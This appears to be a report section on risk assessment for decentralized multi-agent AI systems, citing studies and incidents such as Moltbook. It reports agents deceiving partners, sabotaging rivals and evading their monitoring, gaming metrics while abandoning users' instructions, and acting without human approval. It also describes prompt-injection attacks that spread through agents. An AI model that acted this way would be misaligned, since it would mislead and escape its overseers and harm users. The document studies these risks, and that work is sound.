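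The answers can differ widely among three kinds of system: a coding tool that starts sub-agents, such as Claude Code; an online marketplace that one firm runs, where other companies' agents buy and sell; and a forum for agents that all belong to one laboratory, like the one Anthropic set up for 45 agents looking for security flaws.

The last is the open internet, where strangers' agents meet. This has already happened on a small scale. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the non-profit Sage, the organisers asked agents to interact with agents outside the village. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents built a public code repository where outside agents could contact them, and added themselves to public agent registries.

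The grid gives the typical answers for each kind of system, though individual products will differ.

| Question | Coding tool with sub-agents | Marketplace run by one firm | Forum of one laboratory's agents | Strangers' agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can message whom? | The lead agent and each sub-agent; all of them can share files | Buyers' and sellers' agents, through the platform | Every agent, through the forum | Any agents that find each other |
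| Who assigns the work? | The lead agent, following the user's request | Each company, to its own agents | The laboratory sets the goal; the agents choose their own parts | Each principal, to its own agents |
| Who owns each agent and answers for it? | The organisation using the tool, jointly with its vendor | Each company for its agents; the firm for the platform | The laboratory | Each principal, if anyone can identify it |
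| Who can halt the agents? | The user or the organisation | The firm can shut any agent out of the marketplace; only its owner can switch it off | The laboratory | Each owner can halt its own; nobody can halt them all |
| Who holds the record? | The organisation, if it collects the sub-agents' logs | The firm has the transactions; each company has its own agents' logs | The laboratory | Each party has its own part; nobody has the whole |

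A system whose agents message each other directly can still be under one party's control. Agents message each other most freely in the laboratory's forum, where any agent can reach all the others, but the laboratory owns every agent and the machines they run on, and it can stop them all.

Conversely, a system can have a centralized structure without anyone having authority over all of its agents. Reid and colleagues describe agents from many organisations that all connect to one popular server, for example to get market data. On a diagram, the system looks centralized, with the server in the middle and the agents around it. But the server's operator doesn't know which agents will connect and can't give them orders, and the agents' owners may never have heard of one another. An attacker who takes over the server can send harmful instructions to all of the agents, but nobody has the authority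 to order them all to stop.

It can even be hard to find a person responsible for a shared tool. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later.

Of the four systems, only the open internet is a mesh. The marketplace is a borderline case because the firm has the final say over everything that happens on its platform but may have no say over messages that two companies' agents exchange elsewhere.

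### The safeguard that each kind of authority provides

An example attack can show what an assessor loses when one of these forms of authority is missing. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to copy the agent's files to a certain address, then pass the instruction on to every agent it deals with. Reid and colleagues call the spread of such instructions cascading infection.

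Whoever controls the messages can filter them. The marketplace firm could require every message to follow a fixed format, with fields for a price and a quantity but no room for extra instructions. It could also block agents from using other channels on its platform. The coding tool's owner and the laboratory can do the same with their own agents. When agents belong to strangers, each owner can filter what its own agent receives, but the instruction will keep spreading among agents whose owners don't filter.

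Whoever assigns the work knows what each agent should be doing. In the coding tool, the lead agent asked for a bug fix, so it may notice if a sub-agent returns something else. In the forum, the agents chose their own tasks, so an agent that starts copying files may look to the others as if it has picked a different part of the job. Reid and colleagues describe a more general form of this weakness, in which every agent checks its own piece and none checks the result against the original task.

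Removing the assigner also has an advantage. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that an orchestrator's mistakes affect all its delegates, which generally can't see the full task and so are badly placed to notice them. If the lead agent is the one that read the web page, its sub-agents may well do what the lead agent tells them. A forum has no single agent whose instructions all the others are supposed to follow.

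After the attack, a laboratory that owns every agent can change all their instructions, remove their access to sensitive files and test them together before restarting them. The marketplace firm can't do this to other companies' agents, but it can make repairs and joint tests a condition of taking part. On the open internet, each owner can repair only their own agents. Victims may also struggle to work out whom to hold responsible. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so someone who gets a bad reputation under one name can easily create another.

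An attack spreads less far when someone has the power to halt the agents. The laboratory can stop every agent at once. The marketplace firm can suspend trading, but the infected agents may carry on elsewhere, and their existing deals could still be binding. To reverse those deals, the companies would have to cooperate, use their agreed dispute procedure or go to court, all of which are much slower than the agents were. Reid and colleagues find that when the agents belong to strangers, no operator could stop such a spread alone. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to halt shared systems.

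With a complete record, an investigator can trace the instruction back to the web page and find every agent that received it. One way to do this is to tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag as agents pass the data on. Without a shared record, each organisation may see only a small oddity in its own logs, such as one unexpected file transfer, and has little reason to connect it with oddities elsewhere. Even a single organisation can have this problem, because each sub-agent in a coding tool has its own history. If the organisation doesn't collect these histories, it may have to reconstruct the order of events afterwards.

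These safeguards can't easily replace each other. Someone with an off switch still needs a record to find out which agents have the instruction, and even a complete record doesn't stop them. The number of gaps in the grid is therefore a poor measure of decentralization. The laboratory's forum and the marketplace each have one gap, since the forum has no one to divide up the work and the marketplace has no common owner. But the marketplace can leave companies with claims against one another that no single party can settle, while the laboratory has only its own losses to deal with.

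The answers can also change while a system is running. Coding agents on long tasks sometimes connect to outside services that nobody at their organisation has checked. The organisation can still halt its own agents, but it doesn't own the service or hold the service's logs. While the connection lasts, a system that began in the first column of the grid has some of the answers from the last column.

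## Whether there is a bounded system with someone answerable for it

When a coding agent connects to an outside service during a task, it changes the system its owner assessed. Conventional risk assessments make little allowance for this. They assume that an assessor can list the agents, tools and connections that could affect the outcome, that the list will stay accurate while people rely on it, and that someone is answerable for everything on it.

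The last part can mean either of two things:

- Every agent has some party that answers for it.
- One party answers for every agent.

A company that runs all its own agents has a bounded system and is answerable for it. Ten agents belonging to ten companies can also form a bounded system, with someone answerable for each agent but no single owner answerable for the whole.

In current guidance, Reid and colleagues write that "a responsible party should be identifiable and answerable for each agent", just as managers answer for their staff. They also write that conventional risk management requires a boundary, in the form of a full list of what a new activity will involve before anyone approves it.

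General-purpose agents make that requirement hard to meet even inside one company, because nobody can list everything they might do. Reid and colleagues report that many such systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve them. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent's permitted actions until they can list them all. They could instead approve each of the agent's plans, or treat the agent like an apprentice who earns trust over time. The apprentice comparison is limited, because nobody can discipline an agent and its employer alone has to answer for it.

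### A customer who brings an agent

A retailer might have a customer-service agent that can grant refunds and test it with people playing the customers. If a customer then sends a personal agent to the chat window, no single party governs the system any longer.

The system's new tier depends on the customer, so the same chat window could move between all three tiers in a single day. Reid and colleagues classify the system as federated if a trusted customer has accepted the retailer's terms of use, because this brings the agent under a shared framework. The system is open if the customer hasn't logged in or can't be relied on to follow the terms.

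The risk changes too, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly grants one refund in every 1,000 improper requests. A person who gets a refusal might rephrase the request once and give up. A personal agent could try 500 wordings. The chance of at least one wrong refund is then

person: 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2 percent

agent: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it understates the retailer's risk if the personal agent learns from each refusal. The error rate from the tests was correct, but the retailer wrongly assumed that personal agents would give up as quickly as people do.

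A separate entrance for agents would help only if agents used it. Reid and colleagues point out that an undeclared agent can use the human entrance, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles meant to keep them out. Payment systems have made more progress in identifying agents. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. But an agent can ask for a refund in a chat window without going through a payment network.

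The retailer can still limit what its own agent can do, whoever is on the other side. If the agent can refund at most $50 and only once per order, the other side gains very little from 500 attempts. Reid and colleagues describe this as locking down the agent's scope, with few tools, narrow goals and tests in which staff play a hostile counterparty. These limits make the agent less useful, because every unusual case has to go to a person.

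Such a boundary also has to withstand deliberate attempts to change it. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The researchers planted instructions that made the agent set up a new chat connection, after which it accepted and answered messages from their bot over Telegram. Any list of the agent's connections made before the attack would then have been incomplete.

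### The argument that nobody assesses the interaction

A stronger claim is that a mesh leaves part of the risk with nobody to assess it. The argument has three premises:

1. Some of the risk in a mesh lies in the interaction between agents.
2. Nobody owns the interaction.
3. People assess only the risks that they have a duty to answer for.

It follows that nobody assesses that part of the risk.

The first premise is true but easy to overstate. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline" that means different things to two companies' agents. Say the buyer's agent uses it for the day the goods arrive, and the seller's agent for the day they leave the warehouse. Each agent does what its owner wanted, and the goods come late. Inspecting either agent alone would reveal no fault. But Reid and colleagues note that many of the failures they examine start in a single agent and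 then spread or grow in a group. If a forged invoice fools the agent that reads it, that agent has a weakness whoever it deals with, and its owner can find the weakness without help.

The second premise confuses control with responsibility. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a 10a Labs study of a social network for agents, observes that people's instructions can spread among agents and create outcomes "that no single human directly controls". That is a fair description, but employers answer for staff they don't control from minute to minute, and the same could hold for agents. Companies can also settle who is responsible in advance, through a contract or a platform's terms that define "deadline", assign losses and name someone to resolve disputes. The premise is therefore false for a well-run federated system, and most plausible when strangers' agents meet without any agreement.

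Some failures that seem to arise from the interaction between agents are also one party's responsibility. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000. The fault is in the buyer's own permission system, even though two companies' agents made the deal.

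The third premise depends on who loses money. A company that could lose money from an interaction has a reason to examine it, even if no law requires it to. It can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet and test its own agent against them, though the value of the results depends on how accurately it guesses what those agents are like.

That reason disappears when the participants profit and the harm falls on others. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and couldn't communicate directly. A station owner who noticed the higher margin had little reason to investigate it. The argument is strongest for harms like this, which fall on outsiders, and the remedy is to give someone a duty to address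 them, since self-interest gives the participants little reason to do so.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, is a well-documented case of agents with different owners interacting in public. It opened in late January 2026. People wrote files describing an agent's personality and what it should post about, and the agent visited the site every few hours to read and reply.

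Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that the firm found the site's whole database open to anyone on January 31, and that its records listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. A few people could register a great many agents because the site didn't limit how fast they did so or check that an "agent" was an AI.

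The larger problem for accountability was that an owner's name in the records didn't show who had acted. The database contained the secret token each agent used to prove its identity, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Wiz also found that it could rewrite other accounts' posts, and changed one to confirm this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that such weaknesses make large-scale impersonation possible. Moltbook's team fixed the ones Wiz found within hours.

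It was also hard to say what the system contained. Some private messages included keys to OpenAI accounts, so a mistake in Moltbook's database exposed those accounts too, although OpenAI had no part in the site. Even the number of agents depended on the method of counting. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, far fewer than had registered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 but could not determine which ran by themselves and which had a person typing.

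*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting alone from those prompted by a person. Agents on Moltbook typically woke on a fixed schedule, so evenly spaced posts suggest the former and irregular posts the latter. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Four gaps of 4 hours give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced.

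These shares are rough, because a faulty internet connection could also make posts irregular, and two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's profile, were not associated with the timing score. Still, the result weakens the idea that Moltbook was a society of agents for which no one was responsible. People were probably steering many of the accounts, though the timing doesn't show who they were.

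Moltbook's operator had final authority over the site, so it was not a mesh. After the security breach, the operator took the site offline for 44 hours and made every agent prove its identity again. Li also found four accounts that produced 32 percent of all comments. Their share of activity fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened.

Moltbook's operator had authority only over the site, but many of the agents could read files, install software and run commands on their owners' computers. *When Agents Talk* classified 228,684 posts and found that 3,378, or 1.5 percent, were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal credentials or to have agents install untrusted add-ons. (Its headline figure of 18 percent "harmful" posts consists mostly of manipulative rhetoric, the category where human reviewers and the classifier disagreed most often.) An agent that followed one of the malicious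 posts would do the damage on its owner's computer, where Moltbook could neither see it nor stop it.

In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook and hired its two founders (Fortune, 2026). A few days later Moltbook changed its terms of service. Under the new terms, quoted by Digital Today, "users must take full responsibility for AI agents' actions". On paper, this makes someone answerable for every agent, but the site also has to be able to find that person. Around the time of the sale it claimed 2.8 million agents, of which just under 200,000, or about 7 percent, had been verified by their creators through X accounts, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. For many of the others, Moltbook may be unable to identify the person its terms hold responsible.

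### The comparison with supply chains and markets

Like decentralized agent systems, supply chains and markets have no single owner, yet governments regulate them through their participants. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Such flights are routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, even though nobody owns international aviation.

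The comparison also suggests what each participant should do. Companies already limit what each employee can authorise, stop the same person from both requesting and approving a payment, and investigate suppliers before signing a contract. Reid and colleagues argue that organisations can extend these practices to agents. They also draw on research into shared resources, such as Elinor Ostrom's, which found that groups can preserve a resource when they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. Voluntary restraint is much less reliable, because companies that restrain their agents will lose out to those that don't.

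All of this works because regulators know who the participants are. An airline can't easily operate in secret, and a regulator can ground its planes. Almost anyone can start an agent, and consumers can do it without asking a risk department. An agent may also exist for only a few minutes. Since a fine or a dismissal means nothing to an agent, a penalty has to reach the principal, which requires a reliable link from one to the other. (Schemes for creating that link are a subject of their own.)

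The number of counterparties is another difficulty. A manufacturer with 40 suppliers can investigate each one before buying anything. If its AI purchasing agent encountered 5,000 unfamiliar agents in a day and a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take more than 800 hours. The company would have to automate the checks or deal with fewer unfamiliar agents.

The comparison therefore shows that a system can be regulated without a single owner. It helps much less with systems whose participants nobody can identify. An assessor who finds no owner for the whole system has reason to look for an agreement between the parties. If one of the agents has no owner, that is a reason to restrict what the agent can affect.

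### Harm that several parties' agents cause together

Even when every owner is known, it may be unclear who should be held liable for a harm. Reid and colleagues write that current legal doctrine traces a harm to a principal who has obligations and whom the victim can pursue, but they warn that some harms come from many reasonable actions with "no decisive contributor".

The filter shortage can illustrate this with new figures. A supplier has 500 filters in stock. Ten companies' agents read the same report and each orders 60 within the hour:

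10 × 60 = 600.

The stock runs out, and a hospital that needs filters that day has to close a ward, at a cost of $50,000. If any one company had not ordered, the other nine would still have ordered 540, so each can truthfully say its order made no difference. In general, if *n* agents each take *q* units from a stock of *S*, no single agent is decisive when (*n* − 1)*q* > *S*. Adding more such agents makes this more likely.

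A rule could divide the loss equally, at $5,000 per company. If the hospital could identify only six of the ten companies, it would recover $30,000 and bear the other $20,000 itself. A rule that let the hospital collect the full amount from any one company would cover the loss, but a company that had placed an ordinary order might pay for all ten. Both rules require someone to decide that ordering 60 filters was wrong, which is probably the hardest part of the hospital's case.

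Whether existing law covers such cases is unsettled. Reid and colleagues note that many regulatory regimes rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to agents. They leave that analysis to lawyers and regulators. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability, proposes grading agents by autonomy to help assign responsibility, and uses the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its case study. Such a grade could help divide blame between an agent's developer and its user, but it would be less useful for dividing the hospital's loss, because all ten purchasing agents could have the same grade.

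The law also has trouble with an agent that has no principal, either because someone set it up to act on its own behalf or because it has outlasted the person it worked for. Reid and colleagues say such cases raise the question of legal personhood for agents. Moltbook's terms rule out legal rights for agents, but a website's terms can't settle the question for anyone else.

Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree beforehand who pays for which losses and whose reading of a disputed deal is final, rather than wait for the courts. Compensation then doesn't stall while each company insists that its own agent behaved correctly. The hospital would benefit only if the companies also agreed to compensate outsiders, which they have little commercial reason to do unless a regulator or the supplier requires it.

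## Whether testing each agent shows how the group will behave

Companies that have agreed who pays for which losses still need some idea of how likely those losses are. Each company can test its own agent, but whether the results apply to the group of agents depends on what the company tests for.

A property is compositional if a group always has it when every member does. "Never places an order above $1,000" is compositional, because if no purchasing agent places such an order, a group of ten doesn't either. "Never spends more than $6,000 a week" is not compositional, as the filter orders showed.

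The case against relying on tests of single agents has two premises:

1. Evaluations mostly test one agent at a time.
2. Safety is not compositional.

If both are true, a group can be unsafe even though every agent in it passed its evaluation.

The premise that evaluations mostly test individual agents is probably right. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that most safety research considers only individual models. Developers report many of their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Shen and colleagues cite, covers "agentic safety", but a model can be tested for how safely it acts without a second agent. Anthropic published its August 2026 experiments on groups in a separate research article.

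### A proof that safety is not compositional

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) use two very simple agents to prove that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together. They count an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from a fixed set of dangerous ones. The sender sends a fixed number and stops. The receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets one particular number and otherwise stops. Alone, the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message, so both are safe. Together they are unsafe if their numbers match.

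The same agents show that no list of approved agents can separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. Suppose a regulator wants a list such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together because their numbers differ, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 must be on it for the same reason. The list now includes sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

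A regulator could avoid this by accepting a stricter list that excludes some harmless pairs. For example, it could ban any agent that would run a dangerous program in response to any message. The receiver breaks this rule, but a tester would discover that only by finding the message that triggers the program. If the trigger is one of a million numbers and the tester tries 10,000 of them, the chance of finding it is 1 percent. Agents that read ordinary sentences can receive far more than a million different messages.

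Another option is to test the whole group as if it were one large agent. This works in principle, but the number of cases multiplies with each added agent. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, ten agents have 10³⁰ combinations. Franco and Gershenson show that checking a group can be extremely hard even when each member is simple enough to check fully. People can also split a dangerous job so that no agent does anything dangerous on its own.

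This proves that the guarantee can fail, not that it often does. Few developers would build a receiver to misbehave, as Franco and Gershenson did. They see a resemblance to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used a message board to spread the idea of attacking, but that is their interpretation of the incident, not part of the proof.

### Agents that accept correction when alone

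An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can be corrigible alone but stop being corrigible in a group, even if nobody designed them to misbehave.

They start from an existing model of one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, both get a payoff *u*, which may be negative. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent is unsure what *u* is. The person knows but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

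P(approve) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

A person with a larger β is more error-prone. With β = 1, a person approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time.

By waiting, the agent gives the person a chance to block a harmful action, at the risk that they block a good one. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

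|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An unsure agent therefore asks for approval, while a sufficiently confident one goes ahead without it.

Suppose a company has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget between them, and the joint profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The grid shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

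| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because if both wait, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). When both act, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, which is true of no other combination in the grid. Both campaigns launch without the manager's approval, although each agent expected a higher profit if they both waited.

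What matters is how much agent 1's campaign adds when the other is already running. If *f* is the joint profit, this is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

When agent 2 acts, agent 1 will still wait if *z* meets the same condition as before. If the two profits simply add up, then *z* = u₁, and an agent that is corrigible alone stays corrigible whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. In the advertising example, *z* = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is above the limit of 0.16, so agent 1 acts.

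Agrawal and colleagues slightly overstate when they call the additive case "knife-edge", meaning that slight departures from it break the result. A slight departure changes the behaviour only of agents already near their limit. If each agent expected its own campaign to earn 0.1 and the other's to lose 0.1, the mean of *z* would be 0.08, and agent 1 would wait even if agent 2 acted.

The theorem also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and can override the manager. A company can change the last of these by using advertising software that won't publish anything without the manager's approval, so the agents can't act alone.

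One manager oversees both agents in this example, so the company is not a mesh. An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to a mesh, in which two nations' agents respond to a cyberattack. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Someone with authority over both could tell each agent that the other will wait, but no one has that authority over two rival nations. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with several principals, but they leave this to future work.

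### Groups that did worse than one agent

The proofs concern imaginary agents. Shen and colleagues tested real ones on 12 tasks where the most profitable answer is harmful. They gave each task to a single agent and to a team that used the same model.

Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy whose agents email each other. Shen and colleagues based them on cases in which US federal agencies penalised companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent in 18 months, and mentions that its best customers include poor households and some minority groups, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. In the published examples, a single agent refused to target these people and suggested loans with clearer terms, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to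 defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. A language model graded the proposals using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. People's ratings agreed only moderately with the model's, but both were lower for the teams.

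The other two tasks were to write software, which was scored by running it. One program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams' programs saved money but missed more cases. The other program recommended news articles, and the teams' versions recommended more misinformation. The gaps in ethics for these two tasks were about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.48 for the consultancy.

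Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. An agent whose only job was to make financial projections tended not to consider who would be harmed, whereas an agent working alone had to consider the whole request. Some agents objected by email, but the other agents ignored their objections and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

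Anthropic found another way that dividing a task can make a group perform worse. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and each knew some facts that the others didn't. For example, all four might know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, while each knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. Each agent then knows three facts in favour of A and one in favour of B, although the group as a whole knows four in favour of B. The group gets the right answer only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

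One agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent, and groups of other Claude models in 17 to 36 percent. The weaker groups did worse than the 50 percent expected from chance because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. These models would have scored very well on a test of whether they can weigh evidence, and an assessor might then have trusted a group of them with the decision.

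### Agents with conflicting aims

Some failures can happen only when at least two agents have different goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the copies knew about the others at the start. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

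Agents from every model soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. A test with one agent could not have shown this behavior because there would have been no other agents to sabotage.

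The models differed in how the conflicts ended. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, with all the agents agreeing on a solution. Many of the agents that made peace removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a person to step in.

That 98 percent describes only the final outcome. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before undoing the lockout. A truce may also fail to give the principals what they asked for. In several runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions. The Rust agent looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". If the agents had belonged to three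 different companies, two of the companies would have lost a dispute they didn't know about.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a wider range of tests with far fewer runs. In one test, three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project, and each step paid a different amount for the time it took. Half of the 18 runs failed because no agent took the least attractive work. All three runs in which two of the steps paid badly failed, even though the agents knew that an unclaimed step would ruin the project.

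In another test, two drones explored a grid. Only one could see the value of each square, and it had to tell its partner. The informed drone's instructions put the team's score ahead of its own, but it gave false values in all eight runs, for 56 percent of squares on average. It typically described a good square as mediocre so that its partner would leave it.

A group's failure may still come mostly from one member. Huang and colleagues had seven fast-searching agents and three careful fact-checkers discuss a false news story, and a summary agent then gave the verdict. The summary agent called the story true in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pressure from the majority. But in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story fake than true. The summary agent may have trusted the popular sources that carried the story, and a tester could check for that by running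 it alone.

### Whether the group's structure makes a difference

Most of these experiments compare a group with a single agent, or one model with another, without changing how the agents are linked. They are evidence about groups, but they can't show whether a mesh is more dangerous than a team with a leader. For example, the rewriting experiment had no agent in charge, and Anthropic describes no version with one, so it is unclear how much one would have helped.

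Shen and colleagues varied the group structure by generating 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups with random links. Structure had little effect, though hierarchies scored slightly lower than flat groups for both ethics and business value. The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. Ethics scores fell as the share of agents told to ignore ethics rose. However, every consultancy had a communication director that wrote the final proposal, so even the flat groups had a central author.

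In its game-building experiment, Anthropic told some teams only to organise themselves, gave others a list of roles to fill, and gave others a chief executive who assigned the work. This made little difference, and all the games were bad. That is weak evidence that leadership doesn't matter, because the benefits of a good structure are hard to see when every team fails. The chief executive's authority also came only from a prompt, and no software enforced it.

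The model and the size of the team had more effect. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller fraction of their changes made it into the game. Eighty Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes but got few of them accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, largely because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

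Two systems with identical links between agents can also behave in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues arranged five agents in a line to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents chose the correct plan in all ten runs. The researchers then told those two agents that the senior doctor was highly experienced but might be wrong, and both agents chose the wrong plan in all ten of the next runs. A diagram of who can message whom would not show this difference, so an assessor needs to test agents with the exact instructions they will have in use.

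### What tests of single agents can still predict

Single-agent tests are a better guide when the group's result is the sum of what each agent does. This was true of the 45 agents that searched for software flaws, because when one agent missed a flaw, it didn't spoil another's work. Anthropic compared this group with separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3.

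The separate agents were restricted to the core code, but about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. The group found about 5 core-code flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Testing the separate agents could therefore have given a fair estimate of how productive the group would be in the core code. It would have been less useful for predicting which flaws the group found, because the two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

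Improving a model can also improve the groups that use it. When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy, and the gap in the sepsis task almost disappeared. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.21, so the gap of 0.14 remained. The newer model behaved better both alone and in teams in all three settings, but it removed most of the extra risk of using a team in only two, and Shen and colleagues had to test the teams to learn which two.

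A poor result from one agent may be more informative than a good one. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because both scored low. Testing GPT-4.1 alone on these tasks would therefore have given developers good reason not to build a team from it. These scores were based on Anthropic's principles. A second rubric, based on OpenAI's own principles, showed a gap in only some scenarios.

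Testing an agent with stand-ins for the others can also reveal some of these failures. Anthropic did this to see whether models notice lies. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. A similar test could have caught the dishonest drone, because its partner only had to listen and choose a square. It would probably have missed the worst of the sabotage in the rewriting experiment, because scripted agents don't retaliate.

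## Whether errors are caught at a central check

Some errors get past every test, so an assessor also needs to know what happens to them once the agents are running. The usual assumption is that a central check catches errors before they do harm. This requires every potentially harmful output to go through the check, and the check to recognise the errors it receives. A mesh fails the first condition by definition, because it has no arbiter, and a check that binds every agent would be one.

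Kim and colleagues report that teams whose work nobody checks amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. The difference seems to measure how much protection a mesh loses by having no central check, but both figures are easy to misread.

### What "error amplification" means

The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one architecture and one of six benchmarks. The benchmarks involved web browsing, financial analysis, office work, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, fixing software and working at a command line. All configurations had the same tools and matched limits on computation, so three agents together could use roughly as much as one agent alone.

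Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. One compares failures on whole tasks:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails ÷ share of tasks a single agent fails.

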